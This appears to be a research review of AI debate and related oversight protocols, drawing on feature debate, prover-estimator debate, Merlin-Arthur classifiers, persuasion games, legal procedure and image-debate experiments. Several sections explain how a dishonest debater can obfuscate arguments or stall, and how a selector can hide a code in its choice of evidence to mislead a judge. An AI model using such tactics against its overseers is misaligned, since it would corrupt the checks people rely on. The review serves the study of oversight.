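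The first kind is a conjunction, which asks whether all of K features are 1. If they are, the honest debater has to show all K, while the liar can use its turns to reveal irrelevant features. Suppose K is 4, each side reveals three features, and each feature is 1 half the time. The honest debater can show only three of the four, so the judge's belief that all four are 1 reaches only 0.5. If each feature were 1 only 1% of the time, that belief would reach only 0.01. Kovařík and Carey reach an error of exactly 1 by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and requiring all of them to equal 1, which has a prior probability of zero. A judge who could choose six features without the debaters would read all four that matter.

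The result reverses if the conjunction is too long for the judge to read. Suppose there are 12 features, and it is equally likely that all of them are 1 or that exactly one, at a random position, is 0. The budget is still six. When there is a 0, the judge alone finds it half the time. Otherwise it answers that all are 1, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. In a debate, the judge's accuracy is 100%, because the honest side reveals the 0 whenever there is one, and the judge answers that all are 1 if nobody reveals a 0.

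The second kind is XOR, which asks whether an odd number of the K features are 1. If the features are fair coin tosses, the judge's belief stays at 0.5 until it has seen all of them. With K = 4 and three reveals each, the liar can withhold the fourth feature, so the debate leaves the judge at 0.5. A judge working alone reads all four and is always right, provided it plans its choices as a set instead of valuing each feature separately. If K is greater than 2N, neither arrangement helps.

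Kovařík and Carey also consider an XOR of features that are rarely 1, in a world where many of them are. Each newly revealed 1 then reverses the judge's belief. If there are ten features, each with a 0.01 probability of being 1, and all ten are 1, then with three reveals per side the belief ends above 0.9 if the debater trying to raise it moves last and below 0.1 if the debater trying to lower it does. Such a world almost never occurs, though. Usually at most one or two features are 1, and the honest debater has enough turns to reveal them all, so debate is almost always right. A judge working alone reads six features and is right unless an odd number of the other four are 1, which gives an accuracy of 96.1%.

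In the third kind, a liar can stall. Suppose the answer is yes if a main feature is 1 and there is no unsolved problem. There are ten possible problems, each present 1% of the time. A problem is solved if two further features are both 1, and each of those is 1 only 1% of the time. Each debater may reveal two features. If the main feature is 1 and the only problem present is solved, the true answer is yes. But if the liar reveals the problem, the honest debater would need to reveal three features, the main one and both parts of the fix, so the judge wrongly answers no.

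A judge working alone reads the main feature first, then checks up to three of the ten possible problems. If it finds a problem, it switches to checking the fix. In this situation it is right 80% of the time, and it goes wrong only if it finds the problem too late to check both parts of the fix. But debate does better in an average case, because problems almost never have fixes under this prior and the honest debater can point straight to a real problem, while a judge working alone may not look in the right place.

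| Question | Total features revealed | Accuracy of debate | Accuracy of judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of 4 fair coin tosses, when all are 1 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Conjunction of 12 features, at most one of them 0 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| XOR of 4 fair coin tosses | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| XOR of 10 features, each rarely 1 | 6 | Almost 100% | 96.1% |
| Stalling, when the only problem has its fix | 4 | 0% | 80% |
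| Stalling, average case | 4 | Almost 100% | 96.7% |

In the first and third rows, the judge already knows which features it needs, and an opponent wastes half the budget. In the rows where debate leads, one or two features settle the question, and only somebody who has seen the whole input knows where they are. An honest adviser with the full budget would do as well as debate in those rows. Kovařík and Carey warn that their worst cases could become normal if the judge's prior is wrong. For example, stalling would work routinely if most problems a liar could raise had good answers that the judge considered unlikely.

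### Claims that an opponent can challenge

All three kinds of question become easy if debaters can make claims about features they haven't revealed. For the conjunction, Alice claims all the features are 1, Bob names one he says is 0, and the judge looks at it. For an XOR of 1,024 bits, Alice states whether each half contains an odd or even number of 1s, and Bob disputes one of the halves. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single bit. In the stalling example, Alice claims that the problem has its fix, and Bob has to name the missing part. The judge looks at one feature in each case, whereas in feature debate one side would have to reveal every bit of the XOR.

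One bit of a 1,024-bit XOR settles the debate only because Bob chose it as the place where Alice's claims are false. The bit alone is no evidence about the XOR of all 1,024 bits, so the judge in these games does not estimate the answer from the features it sees.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge has to read in debates of this kind. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step against its two inputs. If the computation is a circuit with s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion gates. Most of those bits give the location of the step Bob chose. They also prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or 20 for a million-bit input. These figures again assume debaters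 with unlimited computing power, and the transcript may be enormous.

### When the opponent cannot find the error

Later work covers the case where Bob's computing power is limited. Unlike in the hidden-features case, Bob may see everything and still be unable to tell which of Alice's claims is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that are too hard for either side to check. Both may know that the argument contains a flaw, but the honest debater can't locate it.

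One solution is to require complete arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that, under suitable assumptions, debaters limited to polynomial time can then verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgments. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in enough detail that people could check all of it, given enough time.

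Prover-estimator debate avoids that requirement by changing Bob's job. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins. An honest Bob can win on average against false arguments with computing effort comparable to Alice's. However, some true arguments also lose. Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion isn't affected by tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A 2026 revision of the paper changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.

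Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplify Bob's job further, so that he doesn't need to recognise an error. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of exposing her is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. With ten independent attempts, his chance of exposing her at least once rises to about 95%.

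If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false one would change the verdict. A random pick would find it only 2% of the time, and ten attempts would find it about 18% of the time. Under Li, Xun and colleagues' rules, Alice loses automatically if her argument is this sensitive to errors. They measure sensitivity by ρ, which is about 4 for a two-thirds majority and n for a claim that needs all n of its parts to be true. In an argument with d levels of subclaims, Bob's random choices expose a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better when Bob's queries are counted along with the judge's.

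This Bob understands the structure of the argument but doesn't know where it is wrong. A judge that could calculate the same probabilities could pick the papers itself. An opponent that can recognise false papers helps much more when the claim rests on exactly 50 papers, because it can expose the lie by picking just one.

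## Can one informed selector replace two opposed ones?

When agents only choose which evidence to show, an opponent has no claims to rebut, so a single agent allowed to show as much evidence as both might serve the judge just as well. That depends on the agent's goal and how the judge interprets its choices. An agent whose goal is to help can convey the right answer without giving the judge any real evidence. If its goal is to win, it can mislead a judge who takes the evidence at face value, but it may fail against one who considers what else it could have shown.

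### Evidence that works as a code

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both. A helpful selector shows the judge a patch of sea whenever the picture contains a boat and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. A judge trained alongside this selector learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, and is always right. *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* (Turan, 2023) uses mutual information to measure how much the selector's choice reveals. The presence of sea carries 0 bits about the class in the original pictures and 1 bit in the patches this selector shows.

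The judge is accurate only while the selector is honest, because the judge is in effect trusting the selector's claim. A dishonest selector could pass off a boat as an island by showing a patch of sky, which would not reveal the deception. Researchers who measured only the judge's accuracy with an honest selector would wrongly conclude that the selector had found excellent evidence.

A second example from Wäldchen's team is less obvious. It has fourteen pictures in two classes.

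| Class | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Suppose one of the fish is a cod that appears in one picture from each class. Learning that a picture contains the cod then leaves both classes equally likely, and the same is true of every other fish and fruit. But if the selector shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B wherever it can, the judge can read any fish as A and any fruit as B. The judge is then right on twelve of the fourteen pictures (86%) and wrong only on the two crowded ones.

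The extra information comes from how the selector chooses. If the picture contains only the cod, the selector always shows it. If the picture contains all six fish and the selector picks one at random, it shows the cod one time in six. A judge who knows this can infer that the odds favour class A by six to one, although the cod's presence alone favours neither class.

### Training against a deceptive selector

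To prevent such codes, Wäldchen and colleagues train the judge with a second selector that chooses features to mislead it. They call the judge Arthur, the helpful selector Merlin and the deceptive selector Morgana. The first two names come from a proof system in complexity theory. Arthur receives features from one selector at a time, without any indication of which, and can either name a class or answer "Don't know!".

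Morgana can exploit the code for boats and islands by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat. Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" when he sees only sea or sky, so Merlin has to show something that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as part of the boat.

Two error rates, both measurable on test data, describe how well this works. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features. The soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana gets him to name the wrong class. Each error is calculated separately for the two classes, and the higher value is used.

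Their first theorem assumes that Morgana plays perfectly. Merlin's strategy is fixed, and Arthur uses the strategy that minimises his failures given Merlin's. A picture counts as a failure if Merlin does not convince Arthur of the right class or if Morgana could convince him of the wrong one. If the share of failures is ε_M, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some subset D′ containing at least 1 − ε_M of the data.

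The proof removes every picture that counts as a failure. Suppose that two of the remaining pictures came from different classes, and that the feature Merlin shows for the first also appeared in the second. Arthur assigns the first picture's class when he sees that feature, so Morgana could use it to fool him on the second. The second picture would then be a failure, and the proof would already have removed it.

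The guarantee covers only the subset, as the fish and fruit example shows. Arthur fails in two cases out of fourteen, so ε_M is 1/7. Without the crowded pictures, every fish indicates class A and every fruit indicates class B, but on the full set each feature is uninformative by itself. A low failure rate therefore does not prove that the features are informative across all the data.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

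Fish and fruit cause trouble because one class spreads a set of features over many pictures while the other packs them all into one. Merlin can use the features in the many pictures, and Morgana can punish him only in the one. Wäldchen's team call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it by κ. For a feature z from a set F, they compute

κ_l(z, F) = P(z present | some feature of F present, other class) / P(z present | some feature of F present, class l)

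Among pictures that contain any fish, the cod appears in the only one from class B and in one of the six from class A, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6. For a whole dataset, κ is calculated by taking the highest ratio available in each picture, averaging these ratios over the pictures of class l that contain a feature from F, and choosing the class l and feature set F that make the average largest. κ can never exceed the number of different features in a single picture. This limit grows roughly with the number of pixels for rectangular patches of a fixed size, and exponentially for arbitrary sets of pixels.

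The second theorem uses κ to give a guarantee for the full dataset, and it no longer needs a perfect Morgana. It concerns precision, the probability that a random case containing the feature Merlin selected belongs to the same class as the case he selected it from. The bound is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α is the ratio of Morgana's success rate to Merlin's on cases that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. If Morgana finds such features half as often as Merlin does, α is 0.5.

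With equal classes and both error rates at 5%, the guarantee depends heavily on κ/α.

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

Features with a precision of 0.90 carry, on average, at least 0.53 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1. With a precision of 0.44, they may carry none, since uninformative features would reach 0.5.

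Nobody can yet compute κ for a realistic dataset. The researchers assume that κ and 1/α are modest, and they conjecture that Merlin would find a large κ hard to exploit. Morgana may also be at a disadvantage. In one of their constructed examples, Merlin can easily find his pixels in sparse images of one class, but Morgana has to find the same pixels among many others in images of the opposite class, which means solving subset sum, a problem with no known efficient solution. Debaters face a similar imbalance with obfuscated arguments.

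### What the experiments found

On MNIST, Wäldchen and colleagues first trained Merlin and Arthur without Morgana to distinguish the digits 1 to 5. As Merlin was allowed to show fewer pixels, those pixels carried less information about the digit, but classification errors stayed low even with very few. Adding Morgana eliminated this measured cheating and raised errors on small sets of pixels, so part of the accuracy without her had come from the code between Merlin and Arthur.

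They then tested the bound on pairs of digits (2 against 4, and 6 against 9). To estimate precision directly, they looked for other images that contained exactly the pixels Merlin had selected. One selection from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them 2s. The bound was always below the measured precision, as a lower bound should be. It was close for large selections but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits. The guarantee is therefore weakest for selections as small as those in the 2018 debates.

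In a test on census records, Arthur saw one feature per person and had to accept men and reject women. The researchers penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex, which created an explicit incentive to hide evidence.

| Is Arthur trained to resist Morgana? | Penalty for showing sex | What Merlin did |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Showed sex |
| No | 3.5 | Showed education for men and working hours for women |
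| Yes | 3.5 | Showed sex despite the penalty |
| Yes | 10 | Hid sex, and accuracy fell to 45% |

In the second row, Merlin communicated a person's sex by choosing which other feature to show. This stopped working once Arthur had to resist Morgana. Merlin could still avoid showing sex if other features really revealed it. When the researchers restored marital status and family relationship to the records, accuracy under the heavy penalty was 71%, mostly because of the relationship feature.

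These are small datasets, chosen because researchers can check how informative a feature is by counting the cases that share it. Turan reports early results on photographs of house numbers, where the selected regions matched the position of the digit 1 reasonably well, but says the method needs improvement for more complex data.

The opponent, Morgana, is needed mainly during training, and afterwards Arthur can classify new cases with Merlin alone. Wäldchen's team also suggest that an auditor could use a separate Morgana to test a company's hiring system. But in their experiments both selectors knew the true class, much as the honest player did in the 2018 experiment. The theorems limit how far a judge can depend on a code, but they don't show that an adviser working without labels would have an incentive to help.

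Ordinary debate does not provide the same protection, because its judge sees both agents' evidence together. The researchers constructed cases that each consist of two numbers, such as [3, 4] in one class and [3, 2] in the other. Every number appears equally often in both classes, so no single number indicates the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur picks the case with the largest total that fits everything he has seen. For [3, 4], Merlin shows the 3 and Arthur picks [3, 4] over [3, 2]. If Morgana adds the 4, she only confirms his choice. Arthur is always right in the debate, but when he has to judge each selector's evidence separately, the best strategy fails a third of the time. A judge trained on debates could therefore learn a code even with an opponent present.

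### How silence becomes informative

Economists have for decades used models called persuasion games to study selectors with interests of their own. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) defines these as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence the buyers' actions. The seller may withhold information but cannot forge it, like the players in the digit game.

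The central result is unravelling, which goes back to work around 1980, including Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the seller can show a certificate of the grade for free. Buyers pay a price equal to the grade they expect, so they would pay 3 if every seller stayed silent. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 would then do better by showing their certificates, and once they do, buyers expect a lower grade from sellers who stay silent.

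| Grades still silent | What buyers pay for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | Grades 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Grade 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end, only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers correctly take silence to mean a grade of 1. They learn the truth from a single interested party, without a rival seller or an investigation.

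The argument assumes that the certificate is genuine, because otherwise every seller would show a 5. It also assumes that buyers know what the seller wants. If some sellers preferred a low valuation (for tax purposes, say), a seller could stay silent to hide a good grade as easily as a bad one.

Buyers must also know that the seller has a certificate. Suppose that 20% of sellers never received one. A silent seller may then lack a certificate, so buyers pay silent sellers about 2.08. That is the average grade of the sellers without certificates, whose mean is 3, and those hiding a grade of 1 or 2. A seller with grade 2 now earns more by staying silent, so the unravelling stops early.

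Finally, buyers have to draw the inference from a seller's silence. Naive buyers pay 3 whenever the seller is silent, so sellers with grades 1 and 2 profit by hiding their certificates. A rival who held the same certificates and wanted a low price would reveal those two grades. The naive buyers would then learn the truth in every case without understanding anyone's motives.

### Scepticism under a budget

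A seller who can show everything differs from an adviser who can reveal only a few features. Suppose there are ten test results, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the judge must estimate their average after seeing two. An adviser who wants a high estimate shows the two highest.

Suppose a single selector shows the judge the two highest of ten results, 0.9 and 0.8. A naive judge treats the other eight as ordinary results averaging 0.5 and estimates the overall average as (0.9 + 0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/10 = 0.57. A sceptical judge reasons that no hidden result can be above 0.8, so the hidden results should average 0.4, which lowers the estimate to 0.49. With two opponents, one shows the highest result and the other the lowest, and the sceptical judge assumes that the rest lie between them.

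The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate.

| Who picks the two results | Naive judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| One adviser who wants a high estimate | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| Two opponents, one result each | 0.083 | 0.067 |

Adding an opponent reduces the naive judge's error by almost a quarter, but only to about the level of random selection. It makes no difference for the sceptical judge. For that judge, one biased adviser is better than random selection, because no hidden result is higher than the lower of the two the adviser shows.

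The sceptical judge still cannot work out the exact average, whereas buyers facing an unrestricted seller could. The judge also needs to know how many results the adviser chose from. If it believed there were ten when there were fifty, it would overestimate the hidden results and put the average at about 0.58, when the true average would be close to 0.5.

### When a second party is needed

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Competition is not generally enough if the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge.

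Competition between two selectors can fail when both want to hide the same thing. Two furnace makers may disagree about whose model is better while neither mentions that both models use a lot of fuel, so a naive buyer who hears from both won't learn about the fuel.

Milgrom and Roberts found that strongly opposed interests, by contrast, can reduce or remove the decision-maker's need for scepticism and prior knowledge. For example, in a zero-sum contest, each side may be free to show as much evidence as it likes. If the judge were about to reach a verdict that the full evidence does not support, the side that would gain from the correct verdict could reveal everything. The judge then only has to interpret the full evidence correctly, without needing to suspect anyone or know what is missing.

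As in these economic models, the two sides in AI debate have opposed interests, but they usually can't disclose as much as they want. This limit may prevent the honest side from showing everything it needs to, as Kovařík and Carey's examples with conjunctions illustrate. Debate therefore keeps only part of the protection that competition gives a naive judge in the models.

### Who should gather the evidence?

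The same question arises in legal procedure. In an adversarial system, the parties present the evidence and the court decides, while in an inquisitorial system the court or a neutral investigator looks for the evidence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares the two in a model where the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure was still strictly better, because the arbitrator could place the burden of proof effectively and so learn something from contests that seemed inconclusive.

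A small example shows how a burden of proof can do this. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the plaintiff can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, the defendant can disprove it 30% of the time. An arbitrator investigating alone would find the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise guess.

| Who supplies the evidence | Naive arbitrator | Sceptical arbitrator |
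|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator's own investigation | 80% | 80% |
| The plaintiff alone | 72.5% | 95% |
| Both parties | 80% | 95% |

When nobody produces proof, the naive arbitrator tosses a coin. The sceptical arbitrator rules against the plaintiff, because a plaintiff with a true claim would probably have proof. That ruling is wrong only when the claim is true and the plaintiff lacks proof, which happens 5% of the time.

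Adding the defendant raises the naive arbitrator's accuracy by 7.5 points and does not change the sceptical arbitrator's. The sceptical arbitrator does better by relying on the parties than by investigating because the arbitrator knows that one side has better access to proof. If both parties had proof 60% of the time, the sceptical arbitrator would be right 80% of the time with either procedure.

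Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a different reason for having two parties. They ask how to motivate people to search for evidence when their pay depends on the final decision. Suppose an official may adopt policy A, adopt policy B or keep the status quo. Searching for evidence for either policy costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The official adopts a policy only if there is evidence for it and none for the other.

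A single investigator who earned a bonus for any change of policy would search for evidence on one side and stop. One search leads to a change 60% of the time, but a second lowers that to 48%, because evidence on both sides restores the status quo. A bonus for keeping the status quo would reward the investigator for doing nothing. With two advocates, each paid if its own policy wins, an advocate who searches wins the bonus 24% of the time, when it finds evidence and the other doesn't (0.6 × 0.4). A bonus of about 4.17 therefore covers the search's cost of 1.

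*Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, also allows payment for the information itself and concludes that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones. This argument for an opponent applies best to debates where finding evidence takes effort, such as those that require searching a library. It applies less well to the digit game, where both players start with the whole image.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian*, studied a jury that treats selected evidence as a random sample. A simple version uses a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. Each side pays for its own flips. The plaintiff reports only heads, H in total, and the defendant reports only tails, T in total. The jury estimates the chance of heads as H/(H + T) and awards the plaintiff that fraction of a stake S.

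If each flip costs c, one more head costs the plaintiff c/p on average and one more tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p). Each side continues until another item would gain it no more than it costs:

S × T/(H + T)² = c/p and S × H/(H + T)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate H/(H + T) is exactly p. If p is 0.7 and S is 100 times c, each side pays for 21 flips. The plaintiff reports about 14.7 heads and the defendant about 6.3 tails. The jury reaches the right estimate without understanding how either side selected its evidence, whereas a lone plaintiff would have convinced it that the coin always lands heads.

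This works because the side with the truth finds favourable evidence more easily and shows more of it. Debate experiments usually prevent that side from showing more by giving both sides the same number of reveals. In the earlier example of three witnesses, the majority side had two witnesses in its favour but could call only one.

The distribution of errors in the evidence also matters. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court, which bases its estimate on the most favourable item from each party, with an inquisitorial court, which averages a neutral sample. It found that neither regime dominates the other. With ten measurements, the midpoint between the highest and lowest has less than half the variance of the average if the errors are evenly spread over a fixed range, but nearly twice the variance if they follow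 a bell curve.

### A contest over the same evidence

*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a contest in which nobody can select evidence because the court already has all of it. Each party proposes an interpretation, and the court picks the one that better fits the evidence. If the court can rank the proposals perfectly, both parties propose the best-fitting interpretation, because any exaggeration would let the other side win with a slightly more credible proposal. A neutral expert would give the court the same answer, so the contest is useful only if the court can compare interpretations but not construct one.

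If the court makes mistakes, a party can gain by exaggerating. Froeb and colleagues give an example with two pieces of evidence, 0.2 and 0.5, where the best interpretation implies damages of 0.349. The plaintiff proposes 0.507 and wins 43% of the time, and the defendant proposes 0.253. The average award is 0.362, which slightly favours the plaintiff, whose proposal is more extreme. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing proposals or as the amount of evidence grows.

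The result changes again when the parties can misrepresent evidence at a cost, as in Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2009). In their model, the two parties never both testify. One testifies if the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. Emons and Fluet identify conditions under which each procedure is better.

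Having two opposed parties may also protect against a judge who misuses their power. In *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, Palumbo considers decision-makers whose preferences nobody can observe. When such a decision-maker has wide discretion, it is best for opposed parties to gather the information, because they check abusive decisions, although they also manipulate what they report. Most debate experiments leave out this benefit because they assume that the judge wants the right answer.

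### Laboratory trials

*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) reports an early test of the two procedures. Students judged an assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Either two people presented the facts for opposite sides or one person presented them all. Some students had first read other cases that led them to expect guilt, and adversarial presentation reduced the effect of that expectation. The facts were the same in both conditions, so the benefit came from the presentation and not from better evidence.

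In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) let law students acting as lawyers buy facts about a case. When the early facts went against their client, adversarial lawyers kept searching longer than lawyers working for the court. As a result, the evidence that reached the decision-maker made the weaker side look stronger than it was. A fixed and equal budget can distort a debate in the same way.

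Later work questioned how widely these results apply. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaška (1975) objected that the non-adversarial condition was a poor model of European courts, where judges question witnesses and direct the inquiry. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) studied witnesses instead of lawyers' presentations, and found that an interview with an adversarial lawyer could bias a witness's later testimony towards the lawyer's client.

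*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) tested which procedure is better at uncovering hidden facts. When only one party knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often. When the other party had some indication of it, the adversarial procedure did better. Debaters who both see the whole input are in an even stronger position than a party with only some indication of the fact.

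### What this predicts for debate experiments

If these models carry over to AI systems, replacing one partisan adviser (consultancy) with two opposed ones (debate) should help most when the judge is naive. A frozen judge should therefore benefit more than one that has learned how advisers choose evidence. A good test would pair each type of judge with each arrangement, using the same budget throughout. Debate's advantage over consultancy should shrink when the judge has trained on the consultant's evidence and knows which answer the consultant is defending. It should grow again if the judge cannot tell how much evidence the consultant had to choose from.

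Leakage complicates the comparison, because a judge trained with a selector may also improve by learning a code in which the selector's choice of features signals the answer. If a judge trained only on random features does much worse with the same evidence, the first judge was relying on how the selector chose as well as on what the features showed. That reliance could be justified scepticism towards a partisan selector or blind trust in a helpful one. An auditor can distinguish the two by substituting a deceptive selector, because a judge that relied on a code will then confidently give wrong answers.

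## What happens when image debates face stronger baselines?

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, comes close to testing whether training the judge removes the need for an opponent. The researchers rebuilt the 2018 digit game, in which Irving and colleagues had compared debate only with random pixels. They added an average over every possible choice of evidence, an open consultant, and judges trained on the protocols.

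### Four cells out of 36

Each image is a grid of 36 cells. The judge, a small convolutional network, receives four of them and assigns the image to one of ten classes. Each of the 58,905 possible sets of four cells is called a mask. A random mask can include blank cells, so unlike the random ink pixels used in 2018, it can be chosen without first looking at the image.

The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each, for six datasets in total. Whitening gives all ten classes the same average image and the same relationships between pairs of pixels, so a linear classifier can't tell them apart. But each class is transformed differently, and this may leave a trace that helps identify the class. A network that sees whole images scores 90.51% on ordinary Fashion-MNIST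 and 97.00% on the whitened version, which is odd because whitening removes the easiest clues. The whitened results probably deserve less weight.

The agents in this study are search procedures with no learned parameters. They choose masks by testing them on the judge, without access to the true class. The consultant searches for the class and mask that together get the highest score from the judge, then commits to that class and shows that mask. In a debate, the first agent commits to a class, and each agent then reveals two cells, either both in one turn or one in each of two turns. Both agents play minimax, so each picks its move assuming the other will make the most damaging reply.

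The researchers report selection accuracy, which is how often the consultant or the first debater commits to the right class, and judge accuracy, which is how often the judge scores the right class highest. They treat selection accuracy as the main measure because people using the system would receive the agent's answer.

### Results with a frozen judge

In the first set of experiments, the judge learned from random masks and then stayed fixed. The agents could search every possible mask. The opponent defended no class of its own and only tried to lower the judge's score for the first agent's class. The table gives percentages, and its debate columns cover four-turn debates.

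| Dataset | Judge, one random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy (both measures) | Debate, selection accuracy | Debate, judge accuracy | Network that sees the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59 | 93.53 | 90.44 | 95.30 | 89.86 | 99.24 |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99 | 94.73 | 71.95 | 93.32 | 75.76 | 99.74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.66 | 79.41 | 72.59 | 79.61 | 77.40 | 90.51 |
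| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.61 | 72.50 | 50.62 | 73.56 | 64.33 | 97.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30 | 49.09 | 40.86 | 47.83 | 42.88 | 70.88 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04 | 44.35 | 31.53 | 40.33 | 33.34 | 69.62 |

Averaging the judge's scores over all masks, with no agents, achieves most of debate's gain over the 2018 baseline on MNIST. Debate's selection accuracy there is 34.7 points above that baseline, which is the judge's accuracy on one random mask, and averaging achieves 32.9 of those points. Debate beats averaging by 1.8 points on MNIST and by about a point or less on the two Fashion-MNIST datasets, but does worse on the other three datasets.

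Debate has higher selection accuracy than consultancy on every dataset, by 4.9 to 7.0 points on the ordinary datasets and 8.8 to 22.9 points on the whitened ones.

The average over all masks is not a four-cell baseline, since it draws on the whole image through the judge's reactions to every mask. The same is true of selection accuracy in both protocols. If p(c | m) is the judge's score for class c on mask m, the three methods choose these classes:

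average: the c with the highest mean of p(c | m) over all masks

consultancy: the c with the highest maximum of p(c | m) over all masks

two-turn debate: the c with the highest max over a, min over b, of p(c | a and b)

Here, a is the first agent's pair of cells and b is the opponent's. All three methods use the same 58,905 sets of judge scores and differ only in how they combine the scores.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose there are two possible answers, the first agent can show one of three cells, and the opponent can add one of three others. The table gives the probability the judge assigns to the true answer.

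| | Opponent adds X | Opponent adds Y | Opponent adds Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent shows 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| First agent shows 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| First agent shows 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The judge is badly wrong about one combination, cells 3 and Z. A consultant that can show any of the nine combinations will pick that one, because it gives the false answer a probability of 0.98, while the best combination for the truth reaches only 0.90. In a debate, an agent that defended the false answer would show cell 3, and the opponent would add cell X, leaving the false answer at 0.30. An agent that defended the truth would show cell 1 and keep the truth at 0.70 or higher, so the first agent commits to the truth. The average, 0.65, also favours the truth.

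Debate can also produce such errors. If the third row were 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, cell 3 would mislead the judge whatever the opponent added. The first agent could then get 0.80 for the false answer and would choose it, while the average would still give the true answer 0.54. Errors like this may explain why debate scores 4.0 points below the average on whitened CIFAR-10.

Judge accuracy is the better measure of what the judge learned from the four cells, and by that measure the opponent adds less. In debate on whitened MNIST, the first debater's answer is right 93.32% of the time, but a judge that sees only the revealed cells is right 75.76% of the time. With consultancy, the judge is right 71.95% of the time, so the opponent adds 3.8 points to judge accuracy, compared with 21.4 points to selection accuracy. On ordinary MNIST, the judge does slightly better with the consultant. The opponent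 helps most on whitened Fashion-MNIST, where judge accuracy is 50.62% with consultancy, five points lower than with random cells, and 64.33% with debate.

### An oracle that can steer the judge

The researchers also built an oracle to test how accurate the judge could become with the best possible four cells. The oracle takes the class predicted by the full-image network and shows the judge the mask that makes it most confident in that class. The judge is then almost as accurate as the full-image network, scoring 99.24% on MNIST, 70.15% on CIFAR-10 and 67.36% on whitened CIFAR-10. The researchers interpret the gap between these scores and those with random masks as room to improve the choice of cells.

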